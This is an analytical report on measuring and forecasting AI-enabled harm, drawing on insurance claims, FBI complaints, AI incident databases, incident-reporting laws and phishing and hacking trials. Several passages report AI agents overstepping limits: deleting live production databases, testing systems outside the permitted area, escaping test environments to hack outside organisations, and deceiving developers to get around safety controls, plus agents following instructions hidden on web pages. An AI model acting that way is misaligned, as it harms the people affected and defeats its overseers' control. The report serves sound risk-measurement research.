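Counting cases labelled as AI-enabled misses AI use that nobody recognises and includes cases where AI made no difference. If a gang that commits 100 invoice frauds a year starts using a chatbot to write its emails, the count of AI-enabled frauds rises from 0 to 100 even if the number of frauds and the losses stay the same. The security company CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", but some of that increase may come from existing attackers adopting AI.

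An alternative is to ignore the labels and compare all losses of one kind with what the earlier trend would predict:

excess = recorded losses − losses expected from the earlier trend

Epidemiologists used this approach during the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared all deaths, including those doctors had attributed to other causes, with the number expected from previous years. If the gang's frauds rise from 100 to 150, the excess is 50, even if no victim suspects AI. The excess is also the more useful number for prevention, because it estimates the harm that would not have happened without AI.

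#### Testing it on insurance claims

Coalition's claims are the best available test because the company knows how many policies it sold. The 2024 figures below are calculated from the changes it published for 2025.

| Measure | 2024 (implied) | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked inbox claims per 100 policies | 0.41 | 0.47 | +15% |
| All other claims per 100 policies | 1.09 | 1.07 | −2% |
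| Average cost of a hijacked inbox claim | $37,500 | $27,000 | −28% |
| Cost of hijacked inboxes per policy | $153 | $127 | −17% |

The 15% rise for the whole year is consistent with Woods's 30% if the first half was flat. Hijacked inboxes account for the entire increase in Coalition's claim frequency, while other claims barely changed. A general cause, such as customers becoming more willing to file claims, should have affected other claims too, but a cause specific to email, such as faster detection, could still explain the increase.

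There is an excess in the frequency of claims but not in their cost. Faster detection brings in extra cheap claims, but these can't be the only reason the average cost fell. Even if every additional claim had cost nothing, the average would have fallen by only 13%. Faster response probably lowered the cost of each attack too.

A rough upper estimate of AI's effect in 2025 is $49 per policy, less than 3% of Coalition's expected loss of $1,786 per policy. It assumes that AI caused all the additional hijacked inboxes, which cost about $17 per policy, and that these led to transfer frauds at the usual rate, which added about $32. The estimate leaves out AI's effect on other kinds of attack, which was probably small since the frequency of other claims was stable, and it covers only the start of an increase that continued into 2026.

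A single large fraud could overturn this result. Without a policy limit, a loss like Arup's would add roughly $270 per policy to a portfolio of 100,000, more than five times the estimated excess. The excess method therefore works better for the number of claims than for their cost. Labels remain useful for the largest losses because there are few enough for investigators to examine individually.

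#### Testing it on complaints and breaches

Investment fraud losses recorded by the FBI rose 89% in two years to $8.65 billion, an average of about 37% a year, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Losses from fake cryptocurrency investments, which make up about five-sixths of the total, rose only 25% in 2025. The total could have kept growing at 37% only if losses from all other investment fraud had almost tripled that year. Growth therefore probably slowed in 2025, the year the FBI tagged $632 million of investment fraud as involving AI.

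This doesn't show that AI was harmless, because criminals could already use chatbots and voice cloning in 2023. The earlier trend therefore probably includes some AI-enabled fraud, and an excess over that trend would measure only the additional effect of newer tools. Two years is also a very short baseline. Still, the result suggests that much of the tagged $632 million might have been lost anyway, to fraudsters using ordinary photos and scripts.

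More people filing complaints can also create a false excess. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, IC3 received 859,532 complaints in 2024 and 17% more in 2025. The average loss per complaint rose only about 7%, so most of the 26% growth in losses came from additional complaints, which may or may not mean additional victims.

An excess is meaningful only if the way cases are collected stays the same, and Verizon's breach files don't meet that condition. Much of the rise in exploits from 20% to 31% of first steps in breaches may come from changes in how Verizon collected its cases, so it would be naive to treat the rise as an excess of about 2,200 breaches.

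Insurers are in the best position to use the method, if they keep a group of policies with unchanged terms so that new exclusions aren't mistaken for fewer attacks. They could also compare claims before and after events with a known date. If the police shut down a service like EvilTokens, and claims for hijacked inboxes then fell while other claims did not, that would be much stronger evidence of the service's effect than a rising trend in claims.

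Comparing losses with an earlier trend is less suited to harm that AI systems cause themselves. An accountant's insurer can compare claims for wrong tax advice before and after the firm adopted AI, but a new product such as a companion chatbot has no earlier trend. Labeling cases as AI-related works better there, as long as the company keeps records of what its system told people. Measuring losses from dependence on AI requires comparing similar outages at companies that do and don't use AI in their daily operations. Insurers would have to record which customers use AI this way before an outage happens.

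## AI incident databases and mandatory incident reports

Harm that AI systems themselves cause often has no earlier trend, insurance category or crime type to show up in, so somebody has to collect the cases one by one. Three public databases do this, mostly from press reports. Newer laws also require some AI companies to report the worst cases to governments.

### How the databases find and merge cases

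The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a report, and editors also search for cases. The editors group all reports about one event under one incident number. The AIID's definition of an incident covers alleged harm and near-harm, so the database can include unproven claims. AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also takes submissions from the public. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues compare with the others, covers only events that become public, so it excludes failures that companies keep private.

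The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead, as described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and an event's label changes if most of its articles receive the other one. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

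The OECD's incident database adds articles to an existing entry for only four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate entry, so a death that makes the news in March and leads to a lawsuit in August may count twice. The OECD doesn't check whether the articles are accurate.

The databases differ greatly in size. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 19,660 entries on December 5, 2026, up from about 17,050 in mid-September, or roughly 33 more a day. AIID added 148 incidents in the three months to July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which is less than five days' growth for the OECD monitor. AIID's incident numbers have since passed 1,780, based on its *Large language model developers* page. AIAAIC has more than 2,000 cases, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026).

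The OECD's larger total doesn't mean it has found ten times as much harm. Of 17 entries from December 4 and 5, 11 were hazards, including a speech by the head of Britain's intelligence service MI6 and a warning from Bill Gates to the US Congress. At least four concerned the same news about AI and encryption, and two of those described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

Incidents vary just as much in size, but each adds one to the total. One entry is about a South Korean pupil who used AI to cheat in an exam, and another covers AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. The models don't always follow the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm. They labelled a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident although bank staff had stopped the victim from paying.

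### The mix of harms

AIID's smaller collection is easier to describe because an editor sorts each batch by theme. The groups below come from Atherton's roundups for February to April and May to July 2026, with a few similar groups combined.

| Theme | February–April | May–July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political manipulation and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal documents | 10 | 19 |
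| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 11 | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| AI agents and cyberattacks | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 9 | 11 |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing, gambling and profiling | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Fraud is the most common category in both periods, as it is in the FBI's complaints. But 14 of the 25 political cases in the second column come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around its election and searched back through the local press. Without that search, political manipulation would have fallen from 16 cases to 11 instead of rising to 25. The jump in cases involving physical systems also reflects a deliberate collection of older robotaxi cases. Atherton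 warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, and the same caution applies to the database's overall growth. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI-related incidents had risen 50% in a year.

Synthetic media stand out however analysts sort the cases. AIID logged 346 cases in 2025, and TechRound, citing the news site Cybernews, attributes 179 of them to deepfakes. Deepfakes may be so common in the database partly because journalists can easily recognise and show a fake video of a celebrity.

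#### Adding severity

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds ratings to AIID's records so that users can compare them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page covers 1,600 incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tracker works. A language model first summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns a type of risk, such as discrimination or malicious use. It also records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, and whether the harm was intentional. In a second request, the model rates the severity of the harms in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. This request includes only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led the model to misjudge some cases.

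Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Humans also disagree with one another. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. This is encouraging for the models, but the reviewers' low agreement is a reason to doubt the ratings themselves, and ten incidents is a very small sample.

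Mylius also doesn't claim that the same score means equal harm in different categories. A ministry could use the tracker to find the most serious privacy cases, but not to decide whether they matter more than the most serious frauds.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* also estimates that 35% of incidents fall under the "high risk" level of the EU's AI Act and 3% under the prohibited level. These shares need particular care because, in the pilot, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers on the risk level less often than chance would predict. Rewriting the instructions fixed the problem for the best model.

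### Comparison with insurance claims

A cyber insurer's files would contain few of the cases in the table. Someone whose conversations with a chatbot reinforced his delusions has no cyber policy to claim on, and neither does a schoolgirl whose classmates made fake nude images of her. Incident databases are therefore better for finding out which kinds of harm exist. They can also reveal new kinds early. Between February and April, AIID's editors recorded several cases of AI agents deleting databases or files they had access to, including a company's live production database. An insurer would probably record such a loss under business interruption or data recovery, without noting that an AI agent caused it.

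AI incident databases are much worse for estimating cost. Of the first 25 scam cases in AIID's May to July batch, six have a sum of money in the title. Five of these are individual losses, from about $2,000 to almost $1 million, and the sixth is $75 million in proceeds from whole scam networks. Without costs or a measure of exposure, the databases can't provide an expected loss the way claims data can.

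These databases also miss most cases. In 2025, the FBI received about 65 AI-tagged complaints for every case AIID logged worldwide. Of the steps between an incident and a database entry, getting press coverage is often the hardest. A bank that loses money to a cloned voice can tell its insurer in confidence, but it has little reason to tell a reporter.

Public reports leave out most of the technical evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that when an AI agent sends private data to a stranger, an investigator needs the agent's logs, its instructions and the record of its reasoning. Companies rarely volunteer these because they can be sensitive. Without them, nobody can tell whether the agent misunderstood its user or followed malicious instructions hidden on a web page, and these problems need different fixes.

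### What researchers have learned from the records

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used AIID's reports to identify six mechanisms by which AI causes harm. Three are intentional: designing a system to do harm, misusing one, and attacking one. The other three are failures of the AI itself, failures of the people overseeing it, and "integration harms", which arise from how an organisation uses a system. Better models would do little to prevent oversight failures or integration harms.

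CSET also concludes that harm has so far correlated only weakly with a system's capability, since many cases involve simple, single-purpose tools. This is a good argument against regulating only the most powerful models, but it is weaker evidence about how dangerous different systems are. The records don't show how often people used each system, and simple tools such as facial recognition have been in use for longer, so a powerful new model could be more dangerous per use and still have fewer entries.

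Records of how companies responded to incidents might help with choosing a remedy. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract responses reported in the press from 9,705 entries in the three databases, and found at least one in 71% of entries. Lawsuits, official orders, restrictions on products and sales, payments, denials, investigations, and training or support measures made up 37% to 42% of the responses, depending on the database. The researchers point out that engineering fixes usually aren't visible outside the company. They also did not check whether companies carried out the measures they announced, or whether those measures worked. Companies therefore can't use the collection to find out which precautions prevent harm.

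#### 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single group of victims, children. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have, 86% of them from the OECD. Two researchers independently classified each incident by the type of harm to the individual, the type of harm to society and the failure most directly responsible, then settled their disagreements. The reports on 112 incidents weren't detailed enough to identify the harm to the individual.

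| Harm to the child | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Dignity and identity, mostly sexualised images and sexual exploitation | 475 |
| Psychological, such as compulsive use and self-harm | 409 |
| Loss of autonomy or rights | 135 |
| Physical harm | 85 |
| Privacy | 75 |
| Financial | 9 |
| Other | 31 |

A ranking by financial loss would miss almost all of this harm, as it does with sextortion in the FBI's complaints.

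Jiao and colleagues attribute 779 incidents (59%) to the way people and organisations deployed AI, 297 to misuse and 196 to technical failures. At a school near Baltimore, for example, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The detector's mistake was ordinary, but it became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, a gap that testing the model in advance would not have revealed.

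The 59% figure is less certain than the ranking of harms. The two researchers' agreement on the type of failure, measured before they discussed their disagreements, was 0.67. That is the lowest score that supports even tentative conclusions, and the paper treats these findings as provisional. Journalists can also see that a school handled an alarm badly more easily than they can see a flaw in a model, which probably raises the figure.

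Jiao and colleagues explain that such records miss some harms because press reports favour sudden, shocking events that can lead to a court case. Dependence on a companion chatbot and gradual persuasion build up in private and rarely produce a single event to report. The high count for sexualised images therefore doesn't show that they do more harm than dependence. Comparing the two would require a survey of children or data from the chatbot companies.

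### Incidents per use

A growing count of AI incidents is hard to interpret because AI use is growing too. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the amount of AI news doesn't show how much AI is used. In a report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which specialises in insuring AI agents, Trout and colleagues tried to build a measure closer to road deaths per mile driven.

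No dataset counts all AI incidents or all AI use, so one study compared how fast the two were growing instead of estimating an absolute incident rate. It took several data series for incidents and several for use, set every series to 1 in 2023, and averaged the series within each group.

| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| AIID cases involving generative AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
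| OpenAI's moderation actions, notices from users, and reports of child abuse material | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Accounts banned by Anthropic, and its reports of child abuse material | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits over generative AI, mainly in the US | Text and other data that models processed |
| | Companies' spending on access to AI models (counted twice) |

Company spending counts twice because the other four series mostly reflect consumers. Trout and colleagues also excluded OpenAI's one-off bulk removal of shared chat links in 2024, when it dropped the sharing feature. Those removals would have made up over 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

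By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

Incidents per unit of use were therefore about a fifth of their 2023 level, a fall of 80%.

#### How firm the 80% is

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after leaving out each series in turn, and it fell by between 69% and 89% from 2023 to 2025. When they left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left out both the AIID cases and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' own disclosures. The ratio rose sharply in that version, but the rise is mostly an artefact of having very little disclosure data for 2023.

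These tests show that the result doesn't depend on one or two series, but they can't detect a bias that several series share, such as the growing under-reporting that Trout and colleagues suspect in AIID. Use grew about five times as much as recorded incidents, so if the share of incidents recorded had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the true rate of incidents relative to use wouldn't have changed.

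A fall that steep is unlikely for lawsuits but possible for press reports. AIID's cases roughly doubled while companies' spending on AI models rose 25-fold. AIID's editors add 100 to 150 cases a quarter, so they could hardly have recorded a 25-fold rise in incidents even if one had happened.

The best-matched comparison uses only OpenAI's data. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message therefore fell by only about 12%, while the main index fell by the equivalent of 56% a year. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, in which case the true fall was larger than 12%. Incidents per use probably fell, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

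Trout and colleagues call their result directional, not definitive, and list further doubts. Their data cover only three years. The incident index mixes harm that happened, harm that companies prevented and harm alleged in lawsuits. Counting prevented harm, such as banned accounts, probably makes the fall look smaller than it was. The usage index mostly reflects consumers, although the report is about companies that use AI agents. Those companies also have good reasons to hide failures. Newer models process far more text to answer the same question, which inflates one of the usage series.

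#### Why total harm can still grow

Total harm depends on the rate multiplied by the amount of use. Even if the 80% fall is exactly right, the number of incidents still rose:

0.196 × 19.26 = 3.77

Self-driving cars also had more crashes in total but fewer per mile. AI use grew about 4.4-fold a year, so incidents per use would have had to fall 77% a year to keep the number of incidents level.

Incidents can also become more serious. Trout and colleagues contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful death lawsuits of 2025. If the average incident had become twice as costly over the period, the total cost would have risen about 7.5-fold despite the lower rate. The index can't show whether this happened, because it counts a ban on a spammer's account and a lawsuit over a death as one case each. If AI losses have a heavy tail, most of the cost will come from a few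 cases that hardly affect the index.

### Who must report AI incidents

Unlike voluntary databases, laws can make companies disclose failures. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in three laws and the deadlines in two of them.

| Law | What companies must report | To whom, and how quickly | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law | National regulators, within 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest | Not yet operating in practice, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
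| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
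| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | A new state office, within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The laws define incidents much more narrowly than the public databases do. California's law covers four situations: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An early version of New York's law set a similar threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before legislators adopted California's wording.

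Hardly any of the 148 cases that AIID added between May and July would meet California's definition. A fraud with a cloned voice wouldn't, and a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot probably wouldn't either, so these laws can't replace the public databases for common harms. The clause on deception is useful because it requires a report before anybody gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that aviation and other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely used system for doing so.

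The laws have not yet produced public statistics. California must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in January 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. According to a December 4 entry in the OECD's monitor, the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both reported that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. A language model wrote that entry from press coverage, so the details need checking. If it is accurate, reports under the European rules are already leading to investigations.

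#### What the reports leave out

The new reports will also be hard to turn into a rate or an expected loss. California's law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it happened during the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't require the cost or how much people were using the model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report more, including the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, but not the amount of use.

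An analyst could therefore count reports and, in Europe, learn something about causes, but would need usage figures from elsewhere to tell whether a model was becoming safer. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem with self-driving cars. Developers of chatbots and agents already have these figures, so a regulator could ask for the number of active users or hours of use on the incident report form.

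Trout and colleagues would rather have insurers close the gap. They recommend a shared database that combines public incidents with policyholders' claims, and they want insurers to encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. They also suggest partnerships with AI model developers to track how much each policyholder uses AI. Together, these would put cost, cause and exposure in one record. That record would still miss incidents that cost nobody money, so for those they propose a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on NASA's database for aviation.

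## Forecasting AI harms from past losses

Loss records show what a threat has cost, but a company or ministry deciding which harms to prevent also needs to estimate what the threat will cost next year, when criminals will probably have better AI tools. Forecasters can start from past losses and adjust for the changes they expect AI to bring.

### Attempts, success rate and loss per success

The forecast for any one kind of attack has three factors:

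expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose that 1,000 fraudulent emails a year reach the staff of an average Coalition policyholder (an invented number). Coalition's frequency of 0.47% for hijacked inboxes would then mean one claim for about every 213,000 emails. At $27,000 per claim, the baseline is

1,000 × (1 / 213,000) × $27,000 = $127 per policy

The forecaster then multiplies each factor by its expected change. If AI lets criminals send 50% more emails and makes each one 20% more effective, while faster detection cuts the average loss by 10%, the combined change is 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.62, and the forecast is $206.

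Claims data measure only the product of attempts and success rate, because nobody files a claim for a scam email that failed. The two are still worth separating because most evidence about AI concerns only one or the other, and because they have different limits. Criminals can send a hundred times as many emails, but the success rate can't exceed 100%.

The fastest-growing threat may not add the most to expected losses. If hijacked inboxes became 30% more frequent, about the rise Coalition saw in late 2025, and ransomware became only 10% more frequent, ransomware would still add more to expected losses if it already caused more than three times the total losses and the average loss per incident stayed the same for both.

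| Claim type | Baseline per policy | Rise in frequency | Added loss per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked inbox | $127 | 30% | $38 |
| Ransomware | $870 | 10% | $87 |

Inbox claims would have to rise by 69% to add as much cost as the 10% rise in ransomware. But transfer frauds that began with a hijacked inbox cost another $245 per policy. If inbox claims and these frauds both rose by 30%, hijacked inboxes would add $112 per policy, more than ransomware. There is no sign of this in Coalition's 2025 figures, where inbox claims rose but other claims, which include transfer fraud, became slightly less frequent.

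A forecast can also go wrong by assuming that one factor will stay constant. Coalition's claims for hijacked inboxes cost about $153 per policy in 2024. Someone who correctly predicted the 15% rise in frequency for 2025 but assumed the average cost would not change would have forecast $176. The actual figure was $127 because the average claim cost much less.

### How much weight to give old data

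The baseline depends on how far back the forecaster looks. For example, an insurer might have 20 ransomware claims in 10,000 earlier policy-years, a rate of 0.2%, and 12 in the latest 2,500, a rate of 0.48%. Chance alone could explain the difference, but probably doesn't. If the rate had never changed, the latest period would contain 12 or more of the 32 claims only about 2% of the time.

Using only the latest data would make the forecast depend on 12 claims, while treating all years equally would hide most of the rise. The insurer can instead count each old policy-year, and each old claim, as a fraction *w* of a new one:

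rate = (new claims + w × old claims) / (new policy-years + w × old policy-years)

| Weight on old data | Calculation | Claims rate | Expected loss at $269,000 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 32 / 12,500 | 0.26% | $689 |
| One fifth | (12 + 4) / (2,500 + 2,000) | 0.36% | $956 |
| None | 12 / 2,500 | 0.48% | $1,291 |

The forecast nearly doubles depending on the weight chosen. An insurer can test different weights on its own past losses by predicting each earlier year from the years before it and checking which weight comes closest. This test works only if the risk keeps changing at a similar pace. A sudden jump in attackers' abilities would call for a lower weight than any past year would suggest.

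The same discount would do harm when estimating the size of losses. If an insurer halved the weight of its data with each passing year, NotPetya, the largest cyber loss on record, would now count as 1/512 of an event because it happened in 2017, and it would barely affect the forecast. It makes more sense to discount old claims when estimating frequency, but to keep old catastrophes, adjusted for inflation, when estimating the size of extreme losses.

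### From a phishing trial to a real loss

Experiments on AI-written phishing can help estimate how much AI changes the success rate, but the result depends heavily on which emails the AI-written ones are compared with. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a trial with 101 participants in four groups. The link was clicked by 12% of people who received control emails, 54% of those who received emails by human experts, 54% of those who received emails that AI produced without help, and 56% of those who received AI emails that a person could edit.

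The click rate for AI emails was therefore 4.5 times that of the control emails and no higher than that of the experts' emails. For a gang that already has a skilled writer, AI would lower the cost of writing but wouldn't change the success rate. The 2026 version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, estimates that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, which is mainly a reason to expect more attempts. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the true rate behind a 54% result could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 75%.

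A field experiment with 7,700 participants is better evidence. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, software searched the web for each recipient's email address and wrote a message based on what it found. These messages had almost three times the click rate of generic phishing emails. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, gives a factor of 2.4. The advantage was the same whether a person or a model had written the generic emails, so the gain came from personal details, which AI has made easy to collect and use.

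A forecaster should apply that gain only to the messages that change from generic to personal. If a share *s* of messages changes, and personal messages work *r* times as well, the average success rate changes by a factor of

1 + s × (r − 1)

If a quarter of phishing emails became personal and personal emails succeeded 2.4 times as often as others (*r* = 2.4), the overall success rate would rise by 35%, much less than the experiment's headline figure.

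Surveys of what people say they would do are weaker evidence. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 180 American workers saw simulated emails with four levels of personal detail. They said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses at the lowest level, which mentioned only the workplace, and 43.0% at the highest, which added a colleague and a shared project. Participants knew that every message was fake phishing, so neither figure is a real click rate. The study used GPT-4o and finished collecting responses by May 2025, so its results are older than the publication date suggests.

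Francia and colleagues also studied reactions that click rates don't measure, and found that recipients grew suspicious of details that didn't fit their work. Of the clearly positive or negative comments on personal details, about a third were negative. People who wouldn't have clicked were more likely to delete the more personal messages than to report them. If real employees behave the same way, security teams will get fewer warnings, and attempts will be harder to count.

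For a click on a phishing link to cause a loss, the victim must usually also enter a password, and the attacker must get past any second login check and find something worth stealing before anyone notices. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) recorded who opened each message, who clicked and who entered data inside an educational organisation. It found that AI-written messages were about as effective as human-written ones. But even entering a password may cause no loss if the attacker can't log in with it.

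Trials of attackers also leave out how AI helps defenders. In the 2026 version of the 101-person study, an AI model sorted 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and never flagged a legitimate one. If companies install such filters while criminals send more convincing emails, the two changes could largely cancel out. The flat share for phishing in Verizon's data fits that explanation, but it would also be flat if few criminals had adopted the new methods.

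### From a hacking test to a real loss

For technical attacks, the closest thing to a phishing trial is a controlled test of security professionals. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. Each person had permission to spend eight hours looking for weaknesses in an identical test network. One member of each pair could use an AI coding agent, and the other couldn't use any AI.

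| Result | With AI | Without AI | AI working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 people | 2 of 20 people | Yes |

The AI working alone found more weaknesses than the average person using AI, but it never got past the outer part of the network. A forecast based only on the number of findings would therefore have ranked it too high. AI helped most people a great deal, but the best individual score came from someone working without it.

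The share who reached the internal network was 4.3 times as high with AI, but multiplying a ransomware baseline by 4.3 would be a serious mistake. The baseline already contains attacks by criminals who used AI. If a share *p* of attackers used it in the baseline year, a share *q* will use it next year, and AI multiplies success by *u*, the change is

(1 + q × (u − 1)) / (1 + p × (u − 1))

If attackers who use AI succeed 4.3 times as often as those who don't (*u* = 4.3), and the share of attackers using AI doubles from 30% to 60%, the overall success rate rises by about 50%. Nobody has measured *p* or *q* for criminals, and the 4.3 comes from only 13 people and 3 people.

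The trial also covered only gaining access, whereas a criminal has to choose a victim, avoid arrest and turn access into money. On the other hand, Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it rarely refused authorised security work, and more capable models exist. An estimate based on the trial could therefore be too high or too low.

Out-of-scope testing could also cause losses. Testers hired by a company could use AI tools and end up attacking a neighbouring system or a supplier. A forecast that covers only attacks by criminals would leave out these losses.

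Tests of models without human participants show what attackers could do with unrestricted access. Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first restricted access so that defenders could fix the flaws. Whether such a model raises or lowers losses depends on who uses it first and how quickly companies install patches, which tests of the model don't measure.

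### Expert models of AI cyber risk

Where no trial exists, forecasters can ask experts for the missing numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, and it splits success into a chain of steps.

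Small changes in the success rate of each step of an attack compound. If an attack needs five steps, each of which works half the time, it succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises each step's success rate to 60%, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time, about two and a half times as often. Likewise, an expert who slightly overestimates the success rate of every step will greatly overestimate that of the whole attack.

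To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues linked each factor to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing models. Experts considered a hypothetical AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty and estimated, for example, how many criminals would attempt the attack with its help. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They discussed their reasons, then answered again. A computer then drew a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values together, repeating this thousands of times to produce a range of yearly losses.

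Unlike a trend line, this design lets the forecaster respond to a new model that solves harder tasks by looking up the experts' estimate for that level, without waiting for losses. It stops helping once models solve every task in the benchmark. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that experts are necessary because the links between what a model can do and the resulting harm are too complex to calculate directly.

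Estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. Nine of the 43 specialists whom the researchers approached took part, and they gave estimates only for ransomware against smaller companies. The estimates for the other scenarios came from a language model that played five different cybersecurity experts.

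For that one ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' success probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts' estimates, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. All nine human experts could be wrong too, so the comparison mostly shows that expert estimates leave the size of the risk very uncertain.

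Estimated risk fell with AI in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top states. Murray and colleagues suspect that this is partly an artefact of how the simulated experts handled uncertainty. For example, if nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $100 million, the average is $10.9 million. If a simulated expert replaces that wide range with a narrow one around $3 million, the typical cost triples but the average falls by almost three-quarters. An overconfident forecaster can therefore get the direction of change wrong for harms with a heavy tail.

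The researchers present their results as illustrations and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The baselines also come from incomplete records, because criminals rarely describe their failures. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. If two experts agree about success rates but differ tenfold about the number of attackers, police intelligence on criminal groups would improve the forecast more than another hacking test would.

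### Forecasts from AI incident counts

Other forecasters extend a trend in recorded incidents instead of using separate factors. One group fitted a curve to the AI Incident Database's yearly totals, giving recent years more weight and allowing growth to speed up after 2021. A second model divided each total among seven kinds of risk. The forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% range of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. Misuse by malicious actors was the largest category in 2024 and remains the largest throughout the forecast.

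The forecasters tested the method on past years. They fitted the model to data up to 2021, predicted the total for 2022 and compared it with the actual total, then did the same for 2023 and 2024. Their benchmark was the average of the previous three years, scaled up by recent growth.

| Year | Actual incidents | Model's error | Simple rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
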